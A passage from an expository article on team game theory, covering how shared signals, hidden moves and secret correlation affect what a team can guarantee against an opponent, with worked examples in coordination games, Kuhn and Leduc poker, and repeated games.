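The second theorem shows that under symmetric observability, a computer can find a TMECor in polynomial time. In general, the problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The computer first splits the information sets, which takes polynomial time, and then solves $G^*$ as an ordinary two-player zero-sum game by linear programming. The variables in the linear program are the numbers $r(\alpha)$ from the proof of Kuhn's theorem, with one for each action instead of one for each plan. With twenty information sets and two actions at each, the program needs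 forty variables instead of more than a million. The last step converts the solution back into a lottery over joint plans for $G$.

Without a signal, finding what a player with A-loss recall can guarantee by separate randomisation is NP-hard, as Čermák and colleagues prove, even if the opponent has perfect recall and the game has no chance moves. They build a game from a logical puzzle with $n$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, or $x_4$ is true". The puzzle is to decide whether one assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

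In the team game version of the puzzle, one member secretly picks a clause and the opponent tries to guess it. A wrong guess ends the game with a payoff of 0. After a right guess, other members, who each control one variable, set the variables in that clause without knowing which clause it is, and the team earns $n$ if they satisfy it. With independent strategies, the team can guarantee an expected payoff of 1 only if it picks every clause equally often and always satisfies the one it picked. This requires a single assignment that satisfies every clause, so the team's problem is as hard as deciding whether such an assignment exists.

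A shared signal makes the same game trivial. For each of the $n$ clauses, the team writes a plan that picks the clause and sets its variables to satisfy it, which is always possible for one clause at a time. Drawing one of these plans at random guarantees the team 1 for any puzzle. If the other members could see which clause the first member picked, and the opponent could not, the team could do this without a signal.

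### Finding the strategy and carrying it out

These theorems make it easy to compute the best joint strategy for a team with hidden moves, but the team still needs a signal to play it. In the coordination game, for example, the solution of $G^*$ is for Ann to toss a fair coin and Bob to copy her, but in the real game $G$, Bob cannot see her move.

Cacciamani and colleagues face this problem in training, where their agents see each other's moves. Before storing a practice game, the researchers delete the teammate's move from the observations. In the coordination game, an ideal set of records shows both players going left in half the games and both going right in the other half. With Ann's move deleted, Bob can learn from these records only to go left half the time. If each player only imitated the records, they would again randomize independently and earn 25. The method therefore gives both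 policies a shared signal as an additional input.

The team can convert the solution by making all its random draws before the game, while the teammates can still talk. It draws Ann's move and, for each move she could make, Bob's answer. The team then instructs Ann to play her move and Bob to play his answer to it. In a longer game the instructions also cover whatever each member might see the opponent do. A theorem of Carathéodory's on averages of points implies that the team needs at most one more joint plan than the tree has leaves.

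A team with hidden moves sometimes doesn't need the signal. Čermák and colleagues show that a player with A-loss recall can play an equilibrium by randomising separately at each information set if and only if the perfect-recall version of the game has an equilibrium in which the player behaves the same way in all the parts into which perfect recall splits an information set. For a team, this means that some best strategy has Bob choose his moves with the same probabilities whatever he sees Ann do. The coordination game has no such strategy, because Bob must go left after one of her moves and right after the other.

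### Teams whose members know different things

When teammates hold different private information, the coordinator forgets more than its own moves, and inflation no longer restores its memory. Control theorists have another way to treat such a team as one player. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) studies teams with no opponent, whose members share some observations and also have private ones. The team wants to minimise one long-run cost while keeping other costs within limits.

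The limits give such a team a reason to randomise even though no opponent is trying to predict its moves. Suppose one joint plan costs 10 and uses 4 units of energy, another costs 20 and uses none, and the team may use 2 units on average. The only single plan within the limit costs 20, but choosing each plan with probability 1/2 meets the limit at an average cost of 15.

Their coordinator knows only what all the members know, and it remembers everything it has seen and every instruction it has given. It gives a member a *prescription*, a rule that assigns a move to each piece of private information the member might have. The member applies the rule to what they actually know. If Ann holds one of thirteen cards and has two possible moves, the coordinator chooses among $2^{13}=8{,}192$ prescriptions for her.

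Khan and Subramanian compare ways of randomising by the probabilities they give to each combination of past observations, past actions and the team's next actions. Members who each privately draw a complete policy achieve the same probabilities as members who randomise move by move, by Kuhn's result applied to each member separately. A team that uses a shared signal to draw a set of separate policies, one for each member, achieves the same probabilities as a coordinator who draws prescriptions step by step. The paper's main equivalence assumes that the number of possible observations is finite.

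So a joint draw before play is also equivalent to draws during play when the team has private information. However, both kinds of draw need common randomness, because the coordinator picks Ann's and Bob's prescriptions together and both of them have to hear the result. Khan and Subramanian point out that only a coordinator who never randomises avoids this requirement. In the coordination game with hidden moves, their coordinator would draw "left" for Ann, remember it, and tell Bob to go left too, so the players would still rely on a shared signal.

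Their model has no opponent, so the equivalence doesn't by itself give worst-case payoffs. Carminati and colleagues include an opponent. For any team game in which players always know how many moves have taken place, they construct an equivalent game whose players have perfect recall, though the new game may be exponentially larger.

### What a seen move must satisfy

A seen move can replace a signal only if the later mover sees it before choosing. In Goofspiel, players see the bids only at the end of each round. Bob therefore learns Ann's bid too late to match it with his own, so a signal is still useful to the team within a round.

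The equality between $G$ and $G^*$ also requires that the opponent know no more than before, which holds because Cacciamani and colleagues split only the team's information sets. Kuhn's theorem has no such requirement, so if the opponent also sees Ann's move, a signal is still worthless to a team whose members know the same things. But the team may have less to gain in the first place, as it did in the coordination game.

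The remaining condition concerns private information. A teammate can hold a private card without harm if no other teammate moves afterwards. Suppose Ann moves once, and then Bob, who holds a card, sees her move and makes the team's last one. The coordinator still knows on Bob's turn everything it knew on Ann's, so it has perfect recall and a signal adds nothing. (A private channel during play could still help, because Ann would learn Bob's card.) If Ann holds the card instead, the coordinator forgets it between her turn and Bob's, and Kuhn's theorem no longer applies. Bridge defenders are in this position from their side's second card onwards.

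When a team member holds a private card, letting one player see a teammate's move can even make the best strategy harder to compute. Gimbert and colleagues give an example with no opponent. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after a die roll, and they win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. In one version, Alice learns something about the roll, and Bob sees neither the roll nor her choice. The coordinator forgets what Alice knew, so it doesn't have A-loss recall. But since neither player sees the other's choice, one can redraw the tree with Bob moving first. The coordinator then forgets only Bob's choice, and a computer can find the best strategy in polynomial time.

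If Bob sees Alice's choice but still not the roll, he can no longer go first, and no reordering gives the coordinator A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues show that one can still rewrite such a game as an equivalent one with A-loss recall if no player meets the same information set twice. But the rewritten game can be exponentially larger. They describe a family of games whose size grows as $n^2$, while the smallest rewritten version grows at least as fast as $2^n$.

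## When the opponent sees the same moves

In bridge, the declarer sees a defender's lead at the same time as the defender's partner. In the coordination game, an opponent who saw Ann's move kept the team from winning anything, partly because that move was also half of what the team needed to win. A move that only passes on information and doesn't affect the payoff gives a cleaner test. Carminati and colleagues describe such a game, in which the team does much worse without a shared signal even though Bob hears everything Ann says.

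### A public announcement

Chance deals a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only Ann sees it. She then announces a bit to Bob and the opponent, and she may lie. Bob and the opponent each guess the dealt bit without seeing the other's guess. The team earns 1 if Bob is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 in every other case. A team that wins with probability $w$ has an expected payoff of $2w-1$.

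If Ann always tells the truth, Bob guesses right, but so does the opponent, and the team loses every time.

Ann can do better by lying sometimes, though not by much if she and Bob use independent strategies. After either announcement, the opponent can use Ann's strategy to work out the probability $\beta$ that the dealt bit is 1 given that announcement. Bob knows only the announcement and his private coins, so he guesses 1 with some probability $q$ that doesn't depend on the dealt bit. If the opponent guesses 0, the team wins with probability $\beta q$. If the opponent guesses 1, it wins with probability $(1-\beta)(1-q)$. These are the two products from the coordination game, with $\beta$ in place of Ann's probability of going left, and the inequality proved there shows that the smaller one is at most 1/4. So $w\le 1/4$, and the team's expected payoff is at most $-1/2$.

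The team gets $-1/2$ if Ann's announcement is independent of the bit and Bob tosses a fair coin. Any informative announcement lowers this payoff. For a given $\beta$, Bob's best choice is $q=1-\beta$, and the team then wins with probability $\beta(1-\beta)$, which is largest at $\beta=1/2$. If Ann tells the truth with probability 3/4, the team wins with probability 3/16. Bob then has to guess against her announcement with probability 3/4, because an opponent who expected him to follow it would follow it too.

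The result changes if Ann and Bob toss a coin before play, out of the opponent's sight. On heads Ann announces the true bit, and on tails she announces the opposite. Bob knows how the coin landed, so he always recovers the bit. The opponent hears 0 and 1 equally often whatever the true bit is, so he learns nothing and guesses right half the time. The team's payoff is 0, the most it can get, because an opponent can always guess at random and be right half the time. Cryptographers hide messages in the same way with a one-time pad, a secret random key that sender and receiver use once.

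The next table compares this game with two variants, one in which Ann cannot announce anything and one in which only Bob hears her.

| Who hears Ann's announcement | Independent strategies | With a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (she makes none) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bob and the opponent | −1/2 | 0 |
| Bob only | 0 | 0 |

The public announcement is useful only with the coin. The coin contains no information about the dealt bit, so it is also useless without the announcement. In the coordination game, by contrast, seeing Ann's move privately served the same purpose as the signal, so the team needed only one of them.

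Because Bob and the opponent guess without seeing each other's guess, this game is not quite perfectly observable in the sense of Celli and colleagues. It becomes so if the opponent guesses first, out loud, and Bob guesses second. The team now gains 1 if Bob is right and loses 1 if the opponent is right, whether or not the other is also right. With independent strategies, the opponent can guess whichever bit the announcement makes more likely. Bob knows nothing more about the bit, so he is right no more often, and the team's expected payoff is at most 0. With a shared coin, Bob is always right and the opponent is right half the time, so the expected payoff is 1/2. Everyone sees and remembers every move in this version, and only the dealt bit is private. Seeing every move therefore does not guarantee the best coordination, even in a game that is perfectly observable in this strict sense.

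### Poker

A bet in poker puts money at stake, but it also tells the other players something about the bettor's cards. In collusive play, the teammates want to exploit the second effect. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination in team games*, point out that teammates can skew their strategies so that certain actions signal particular cards, and that in this way "information can be silently propagated in the clear". An opponent who knows the team's strategy reads the same bets, however, and learns about as much from them as the teammate does. (They may draw slightly different conclusions because they hold different cards.)

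A shared signal lets a teammate infer more from a bet than the opponent can. Suppose the deck has twelve cards numbered 1 to 12, and Ann and her teammate Bob have two joint plans. In both, Ann bets with the 11 and the 12. She also bluffs with the 1 in the first plan and with the 2 in the second. If the team picks a plan at random before the deal, a bet from Ann leaves four possible cards for the opponent and three for Bob. To the opponent, Ann's betting looks the same as if she had chosen her bluffs with a private coin.

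Researchers usually measure these effects on two small games. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Each can add at most one more chip in a single round of betting, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins. Leduc poker has several suits, a second round of betting and a shared face-up card dealt between the rounds, and a player who pairs that card wins. Two of the three players form the team and pool their winnings. All betting is public, so both games are perfectly observable.

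In *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) computed how much a team can guarantee when it draws from a limited number of joint plans. In each plan, one teammate follows a fixed rule and the other may randomise privately. The team needs no signal if it has only one plan, and one shared coin, which may be biased, if it has two. The last column gives the TMECor value, which allows any number of plans. Payoffs are in chips per hand, and game size is the number of leaves in the tree.

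| Game (leaves) | Opponent acts | One plan, no signal | Two plans, one shared coin | Any shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards (312) | First | 0.0208 | 0.0379 | 0.0379 |
| | Second | 0.0018 | 0.0246 | 0.0265 |
| | Third | −0.0417 | −0.0417 | −0.0417 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards (17,160) | First | 0.0470 | 0.0655 | 0.0664 |
| | Second | 0.0128 | 0.0367 | 0.0380 |
| | Third | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0140 |
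| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise (6,477) | First | 0.0326 | 0.1934 | 0.1987 |
| | Second | 0.1333 | 0.1899 | 0.2530 |
| | Third | 0.1461 | 0.1672 | 0.2148 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises (8,762) | First | 0.2609 | 0.3767 | 0.5493 |
| | Second | 0.3125 | 0.5660 | 0.6284 |
| | Third | 0.2609 | 0.3682 | 0.5155 |

The one-plan column is only a lower bound on what the team can earn without a signal, since both teammates might do better by randomising privately. The last column is an upper bound, so a signal is worth at most the difference between the two. Exact figures for independent play are hard to compute, but Farina and colleagues report that teams with a shared signal earn substantially more than teams without one.

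Where the two columns agree, the signal adds nothing to the team's value. They agree in four-card Kuhn poker when the opponent acts last, and in the three-card version (78 leaves), where the team's value is 0 in every seat with or without a signal. In these cases, a team with one player using a fixed strategy and one who randomises already does as well as any team could without talking.

In twelve-card Kuhn poker, a single shared coin closes about 95 per cent of the difference between the two columns when the opponent acts first or second, and 85 per cent when the opponent acts third. The share varies more in three-rank Leduc poker, where it is 97 per cent if the opponent acts first but only 31 per cent if the opponent acts third. A richer game gives the team more occasions to disguise what its bets mean, and the team has to use the same coin for all of them.

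The team's result also depends on where the opponent sits. With twelve cards, the team wins 0.0664 chips per hand from an opponent who acts first and loses 0.0140 to one who acts last, after both teammates have bet or checked. Acting last helps in any poker game, so we can't attribute the difference to signalling alone. In Leduc poker, the results don't follow a regular order by seat.

Carminati and colleagues computed many of the same values with a different algorithm, and the two sets agree to the three decimals reported. They also solved larger games with a shared signal and the opponent acting last. In Kuhn poker, the team's value rises from −0.042 with four cards to −0.024 with six, −0.019 with eight and −0.014 with twelve, while the tree grows from 601 nodes to 33,001. In Leduc poker with two ranks, raising the limit on bets per round from two to five increases the value from 0.516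 to 0.953 and the tree from 15,659 nodes to 1,299,005. More betting raises the value in at least two ways, by letting the teammates convey more information and by putting more chips in the pot.

Earlier figures need some caution because Farina and colleagues estimated them with an iterative method that approaches the optimum gradually, and reported the results after 1,000 steps. For four-rank Leduc poker with the opponent acting last, they got −0.0223, which suggests that even a coordinated team loses. Their 2021 paper gives an exact value of 0.1073.

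### Playing the coordination game again and again

Each hand of poker has a new deal, but teammates who play many rounds build up a shared history. Whether they can use this history as a shared signal depends on which parts of it the opponent has seen.

Ann, Bob and the opponent play the coordination game for $T$ rounds, choosing simultaneously in each round, with $K=100$ as before. Ann and Bob receive no signal before play.

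After the first round, Ann and Bob both know which sides they chose, so they could agree to keep going to the side Ann chose. They would never mismatch again, but the opponent also saw the first round and knows the rule. The opponent can therefore go to the other side every time, and the team would get nothing from then on.

No other rule gets the team more than 25 per round. Ann's and Bob's private coins are independent at the start, and each choice the opponent sees gives information only about the coins of the player who made it. So, given the public record, Ann's next choice is still independent of Bob's, however long the record gets. Each round is then like a single play in which nobody sees anything, where the team can guarantee at most $K/4$.

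A shared coin tossed before play would help Ann and Bob for only one round. Once they have used it to pick a side together, the opponent sees the side and can infer how the coin landed. To earn 50 in all $T$ rounds, Ann and Bob need $T$ coins.

**Only the teammates see past moves.** Now the opponent sees neither the moves nor the payoffs. In the first round, Ann and Bob toss private coins and earn 25 on average. From the second round on, both go to the side Ann chose in the first. The opponent never finds out which side that was, so the team earns 50 on average in every later round. The average over $T$ rounds is

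$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac K4+(T-1)\frac K2\right)=\frac K2-\frac{K}{4T}.$$

The team's average payoff per round is 37.5 over two rounds, 47.5 over ten and 49.75 over a hundred. The team can't do better. The players share no secret in the first round, so they can get at most 25, and an opponent who tosses fair coins limits them to 50 in every later round. One secret bit lasts for the whole game because the opponent can't learn anything about it from what they observe.

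**The opponent sees only its own payoffs.** An opponent who notices its losses would immediately spoil that scheme. If it goes left in the second round and loses 100, it learns that Ann and Bob will stay on the left. If it loses nothing, it learns that they will stay on the right. Either way, it can avoid them afterwards.

The team can still average more than 25 per round by playing in pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, Ann and Bob choose sides by tossing private coins. If they choose different sides, both go to the side Ann chose in the first round. If they choose the same side, they toss private coins again. Suppose the opponent goes left in the first round. With probability 1/4, Ann and Bob both went left and the team earns 100. The opponent then knows they will toss coins again, which earns the team 25 on average in the second round. Otherwise the team earns nothing, and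 three cases are equally likely: Ann went left and Bob right, Ann went right and Bob left, or both went right. In the second round, they respectively both go left, both go right, or toss coins. Whichever side the opponent picks, it meets both of them with probability $\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac5{12}$. The second round therefore earns the team $100\left(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac5{12}\right)=37.5$ on average, and the average over both rounds is 31.25.

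In the first round of a pair, the two teammates move independently. If their moves differ, they share a small secret, which is who made which move. They use the secret to coordinate in the second round, and the opponent can then infer part of it from its payoff. This is a crude version of what game theorists call secret correlation.

### Making secrets and spending them

Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala determined in 2007 how much a team can earn in the long run when the opponent sees its past moves only imperfectly. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, prove a slightly more general version of this result using information theory. After each round, the teammates see everyone's moves, while the opponent sees its own move and a signal $S$ that depends on the team's moves, possibly with noise. The teammates can randomise privately, but their only common source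 of randomness is the history of play. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the teammates also see $S$, and Valizadeh and Gohari show that the team earns just as much if they don't.

The result measures secrets by their entropy, $H$, which counts in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two separate fair coins 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads 0. Let $Q$ be the shared secret that the team uses in a typical round, and let $A$ be the pair of moves that Ann and Bob then make, each randomising privately given $Q$. The team can keep playing this way indefinitely if

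$$H(Q,A\mid S)\ \ge\ H(Q).$$

The left side is the opponent's remaining uncertainty about the secret and the moves after seeing the signal. The right side is the amount of secret material the team will need for the next round. Both teammates know $Q$ and $A$, so whatever the opponent doesn't know about them can serve as new secret material. The team may also divide its time between two ways of playing, in which case the condition has to hold only on average. The team's long-run value is the highest payoff it can guarantee under this condition.

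A rearrangement makes the trade-off easier to see. The condition is equivalent to

$$H(A\mid Q)\ \ge\ I(A;S),$$

where $I(A;S)$, the mutual information between the team's moves and the signal, is what the opponent learns. The left side is the fresh private randomness that Ann and Bob put into their moves. So in each round, on average, the teammates must add at least as much new randomness as the opponent's view takes away. But randomness that Ann and Bob add privately makes them mismatch. Matching perfectly spends secrets without replacing any.

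The condition gives the same results as before in the two extreme cases. If the opponent sees all past moves, then $I(A;S)=H(A)$, and the condition forces the moves to be independent of the secret, so the team can use only private coins and gets 25 a round. If the opponent sees nothing, the condition always holds and the team's payoff approaches 50 a round.

In between, take an opponent who sees both teammates' choices after half the rounds, picked at random, and learns nothing about the others, not even the payoff. Ann and Bob could alternate between two ways of playing:

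- In a round of private coins, they add 2 bits of fresh randomness. The opponent sees the round half the time, so on average 1 bit stays secret. The round earns 25.
- In a round of copying, both go to the side given by a secret bit. They add nothing fresh, and the opponent learns the bit half the time, so they lose half a bit on average. The round earns 50.

One round of coin flips therefore supplies enough secret bits for two rounds of copying, and the team averages $(25+50+50)/3\approx 41.7$. It does slightly better by generating and using secret bits in the same round. Each teammate independently follows the secret bit with probability 0.92 and otherwise chooses the opposite side. They then choose the same side 85 per cent of the time and average about 42.6. Their deviations add 0.804 secret bits per round, and the opponent removes 0.801 by observing their moves.

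The same calculation for other chances of being seen gives the following averages.

| Chance that the opponent sees a round | Alternating coins and copying | Copying with deviations in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/4 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| 1/2 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| 3/4 | 35.0 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

The team can secure these payoffs and might earn more with a better mixture. Even when the opponent misses only a quarter of the rounds, the team can get well above 25. *Maxmin computation and optimal correlation in repeated games with signals* (Gossner, Laraki and Tomala) gives a method for finding the exact optimum in three-player games where each player has two actions, which include the coordination game. The published version, *Informationally optimal correlation* (2009), fully describes the optimal solutions for teammates with two actions each and computes the values of some repeated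 games.

### Turning half-seen moves into a clean secret

An entropy budget shows that enough secrecy exists, but Ann and Bob still have to extract it. They don't know which rounds the opponent saw, so they can't pick an unseen one. Instead, they can combine many rounds. For example, Ann could choose left or right by a private coin flip in each of ten rounds, and the secret bit could be whether she went left an odd or even number of times. An opponent who missed even one of these rounds knows nothing about the bit, and an opponent who sees each round with probability 1/2 sees all ten less than once in a thousand times.

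This is safe but wasteful, since it gets 1 bit out of rounds that contain about 10 secret bits. Valizadeh and Gohari use hashing, a more efficient form of the same idea. Before play, the team agrees on a function that turns a long record of moves into a shorter string of bits. For long enough records, some such function produces a string nearly as long as the number of secret bits in the record, and the opponent knows almost nothing about that string.

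The teammates divide play into blocks. In the first, they have no secret yet and play independently. They hash this block's moves into a secret, which they use to coordinate in the second block while adding fresh private randomness. They then hash the old secret and the second block's moves together to get the secret for the third block, and so on. In the example with a half-seeing opponent, independent play produces 1 secret bit per round and copying with deviations needs 1 per round. The first block has to produce slightly more secret bits than the second one uses, so in the construction it is twice as long as each later block.

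The first block earns only 25 a round, but its share of the total shrinks as the team plays more blocks. The hashed secrets also leak slightly. These leaks accumulate, and the bound on them can triple with each block. The team therefore fixes the number of blocks first, then makes each one long enough that even the last secret leaks very little. This means the theorem describes very long games. In a short game, the low-earning first block and the leaks can take away much of the gain.

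### A signal that leaks

The same kind of accounting applies when a team shares an outside signal that partly leaks to the opponent. Valizadeh and Gohari study a single player who must draw all randomness from such a source, in a game where both players see all past moves. A team can act as that player if its members read the same source and use no private randomness.

Suppose Ann and Bob receive one fair coin toss per round, and the opponent sees each toss with probability 1/2 before choosing. This source supplies half a secret bit per round. The team does best by combining the tosses into one fully secret bit for every second round. It then earns 50 in those rounds and nothing in the rounds between, when the opponent can predict its side. The average of 25 is the most this source can secure, and no more than two private coins would earn without it. Using exactly half a bit in every round,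 by going left together with probability 0.11 and right together otherwise, guarantees only 11. In general, a source that supplies $h$ secret bits per round secures $50h$ in this game, up to a full bit.

The proof implies that the team would gain nothing in the long run from being told which tosses the opponent saw. With that information it could keep only the unseen tosses, but hashing gives it the same amount of secrecy without it. A follow-up paper, *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019), studies how the guaranteed payoff converges as the number of rounds grows, and shows that a finite game never guarantees more than the long-run payoff.

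A team can also keep some secrets from an opponent that watches every move if the opponent has a short memory. If Ann and Bob remember the moves from fifty rounds ago and the opponent doesn't, those moves are common knowledge only between the teammates. *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders. Application to Repeated Games* (2012) traces a series of results, starting with Lehrer in 1988, that also use entropy to find what players with limited recall can secure.

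### When nobody can react

Secrecy matters only because the opponent can respond to what it learns. In 2006, Gossner, Hernández and Neyman studied a team that faces a random sequence of states instead of an opponent, so the team doesn't need secrecy. One teammate knows the whole sequence in advance, and the other has to learn about it from the first one's moves.

Suppose a fair coin replaces the opponent in each round of the coordination game. Ann knows all the tosses in advance, while Bob sees each toss and each of Ann's moves only after the round. If Ann matches the coin every time, Bob has to guess and the team averages 50. If she instead uses every odd round to show Bob the next toss, then Ann, Bob and the coin all match with probability 1/4 in odd rounds and always match in even rounds, so the average is 62.5.

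Ann can do still better by signalling in rounds that Bob gets wrong, since these are lost whatever she chooses. The team divides play into blocks of three rounds, and Bob always goes to the side that comes up more often in the block. Ann signals the side for the next block through her choice in the first round that Bob gets wrong, or in the third round if he gets the first two right. She knows in advance which rounds he will get wrong because she knows the tosses and his rule. Three times in four, Bob is right twice and the signal doesn't affect the payoff. Otherwise he is right in all three rounds, and Ann's signal loses the third round half the time. The team wins 2.125 rounds out of three on average, which comes to 70.8 per round.

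Gossner, Hernández and Neyman characterised what such a team can achieve. *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders. Application to Repeated Games* explains that their condition amounts to a familiar one from communication engineering, that the team's strategy cannot require Bob to receive information about the states faster than Ann's moves can convey it. Ann can signal openly here because the coin tosses do not depend on her moves. An opponent who saw her moves would react to them, and the need to keep her signals secret would further limit what the team could achieve.

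## What a team loses when its members' moves are hidden

An opponent who sees the team's moves can use them against the team. Hiding every move prevents this but also stops teammates from reacting to one another. Basilico and colleagues measure the resulting loss by the **price of uncorrelation**, which is the payoff a team can guarantee with a shared signal divided by the payoff it can guarantee with independent strategies. In the coordination game with all moves hidden, the price is 50/25, or 2.

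The ratio only makes sense if all payoffs are on a fixed scale, so Basilico and colleagues first convert them to numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 100 to every payoff in the coordination game would leave a signal's value to the team at 25 but lower the ratio to 150/125, or 1.2.

### More players and more actions

Suppose there are $n$ players, including the opponent, and each has $m$ actions. All choose at once, and the team earns 1 if everyone picks the same action and 0 otherwise. With a signal, the teammates draw one action at random and all take it. They match the opponent with probability $1/m$ whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can prevent them from doing better by also choosing at random.

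Without a signal, the teammates do best by each choosing an action independently and uniformly at random, so all $n-1$ choose the opponent's action with probability $1/m^{n-1}$. The argument from the two-action game extends to show that they cannot guarantee more. If they guarantee $v$, then for each action, the product of their $n-1$ probabilities of choosing it is at least $v$, so the average of those probabilities is at least $v^{1/(n-1)}$. These averages sum to 1 over the $m$ actions, so $m\,v^{1/(n-1)}\le 1$ and therefore $v\le 1/m^{n-1}$.

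The price of uncorrelation in this game is therefore

$$\frac{1/m}{1/m^{n-1}}=m^{n-2}.$$

With ten actions and four players, the three teammates guarantee 1/10 with a signal and 1/1,000 without one, a hundredfold difference. With a fourth teammate, they would still guarantee 1/10 with a signal but only 1/10,000 without one.

The limit of 2 for two teammates with two actions is one case of a general bound. The price is at most $m^{n-2}$ in any game with simultaneous moves and payoffs between 0 and 1. Basilico and colleagues prove this by turning any lottery over joint actions into independent strategies. The first teammate plays each action with the same probability as in the lottery. Every other teammate chooses with equal probability among the actions the lottery can give them. If the lottery guarantees $v$, these strategies guarantee at least $v/m^{n-2}$, and a computer can find them in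 polynomial time.

Suppose the lottery picks a certain joint action with probability $p$. The first teammate plays their part in it with probability at least $p$, and each of the other $n-2$ teammates plays theirs with probability at least $1/m$, so the team plays the joint action with probability at least $p/m^{n-2}$. Since no payoff is negative, other joint actions cannot lower the total. If the lottery uses only a few actions for each teammate, their number can replace $m$ in the bound.

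In the coordination game with payoffs of 50 for left and 100 for right, the best lottery sends both teammates left with probability 2/3 and guarantees 33.3. In the construction, Ann goes left with probability 2/3 and Bob tosses a fair coin. They earn $50\cdot\tfrac13$ against an opponent who goes left and $100\cdot\tfrac16$ against one who goes right. Both equal 16.7, exactly half of what the lottery guarantees. The best independent strategies earn only slightly more, 17.2.

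### Lost randomness and lost information

In games with several stages, hidden moves can hurt a team by preventing its members from randomising together or from learning what a teammate knows. Celli and Gatti use their spy, the teammate who sees the opponent's move but cannot signal it through play, to distinguish these two losses.

When the opponent moves first and a spy is added to the matching game with ten actions and three teammates, the team's guaranteed payoffs are as follows.

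| | Independent strategies | Shared signal | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the spy | 1/1000 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| With the spy | 1/1000 | 1/10 | 1 |

A signal makes up for the lost randomness and raises the payoff a hundredfold in both rows. Making up for the lost information raises it another tenfold, but this requires a private channel to the spy.

Celli and Gatti use games of this kind to show how large each loss can be in a game with $L$ final outcomes. The last column gives the ratio for games with about 2,000 outcomes.

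| Comparison | Example | Ratio | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal against no signal | Ten teammates, two actions each, no spy | $L/4$ | 512 |
| Full communication against no signal | The same game with a spy | $L/2$ | 1,024 |
| Full communication against signal | A spy and one other teammate, 45 actions | $\sqrt L$ | 45 |

These ratios come from particular games, so they show only that the loss can be at least this large. In the last example, only one teammate has a real choice, so that player has nobody to randomise with, and the whole loss comes from missing information.

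### Teams with no opponent

A team with no opponent has no need to randomise, so it loses nothing by lacking a signal. If the game also has no chance moves, the team loses nothing when its members' moves are hidden, because Bob already knows from the joint plan what Ann will do.

Chance moves make a difference. Suppose Ann draws one of ten cards, makes one of ten moves, and Bob has to name the card. If he sees her move, she can use it to tell him the card, so they can always win. If he doesn't, they win one time in ten, with or without a signal.

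Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, study this loss by treating a team as a single forgetful player. They define the value of recall as the ratio of what the player would earn if it remembered everything it had once known to what it actually earns. In the card game it is 10. They prove that with no opponent and the best possible play, forgetting can reduce the player's earnings only if chance has moved or the player can meet the same information set more than once in a single play. The second can't happen to a team whose members each remember their own moves, so such a team can lose only information about what chance did.

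A team can still do badly because of the way it looks for a strategy. In an example from Basilico and colleagues, the opponent has only one action and the teammates earn 1 if they all choose the same action. Three teammates with ten actions each could earn 1 by agreeing on one. But if they start by choosing uniformly at random, they all match only one time in a hundred, and no teammate can improve on this alone, because each action is equally likely to match the other two. A method that adjusts one teammate at a time therefore stays at an average payoff of 1/100.

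### How large the loss is in practice

The losses are much smaller in randomly generated games than in the worst case. Basilico and colleagues tested 100 games for each combination of players and actions, with three to five players and payoffs between 0 and 1. In three-player games with many actions, a signal raised the team's payoff by about 15 per cent on average, whereas the worst-case loss for three players with 100 actions is a factor of 100. The 15 per cent may overstate the gain, because their solver may not have found the best independent strategies to compare with the signal.

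Celli and Gatti generated random game trees with three to five players, two actions at each decision and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They made 20 trees for each setting and varied how much the players could see. In three-player games with 2,048 final outcomes, the team earned on average less than twice as much with full communication as with a signal, while the worst-case ratio is above 45. The loss grew as the players could see less, and Celli and Gatti suggest that it may be largest when everyone moves at the same time.

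These tests are unlikely to show a large loss. Suppose two teammates and an opponent have 100 actions each, and every payoff is an independent draw between 0 and 1. If the teammates choose at random, their expected payoff against any one reply is the average of 10,000 draws, which is close to 1/2. The opponent's best reply lowers this only to about 0.49. No strategy can earn more than 1, so the price of uncorrelation cannot be much above 2. Random payoffs also rarely penalize teammates for mismatched actions, whereas the matching game does.

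Basilico and colleagues also tested random games of four more structured types, with less uniform results. In three of the types, the team lost little by playing without a signal. In the fourth, Bertrand oligopoly, firms compete on price, and a signal became more valuable as the number of actions grew.

In other games the loss is moderate. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a team that sends travellers across a road network while interceptors raise the cost of some roads. One application is fare evasion, where inspectors choose which entrances to check. Suppose there are ten separate routes of equal length and one interceptor, and the team incurs the cost of each route once, however many travellers take it. With a signal, three travellers all take the same random route. Without one, they choose independently and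 use $10(1-0.9^3)=2.71$ different routes on average, so their cost is 2.71 times as high.

Three teammates with ten actions each lose a factor of 100 in the matching game. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference between this game and their route games to the opponent, an interceptor who can make a route worse but can't close it. They prove that in all their games the factor lost grows at most in proportion to the number of travellers, and also at most in proportion to the smallest number of roads whose removal would cut the start off from the destination.

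The price can also be close to 1 when the gain from a signal matters to the players. In four-card Kuhn poker with the opponent acting second, a team can guarantee at least 0.0018 chips per hand without a signal and 0.0265 with one. The team can win at most 2 chips in a hand and lose at most 4, so rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 turns these figures into 0.667 and 0.671. The price is then at most about 1.006, although the signal may multiply the team's winnings by as much as fifteen.

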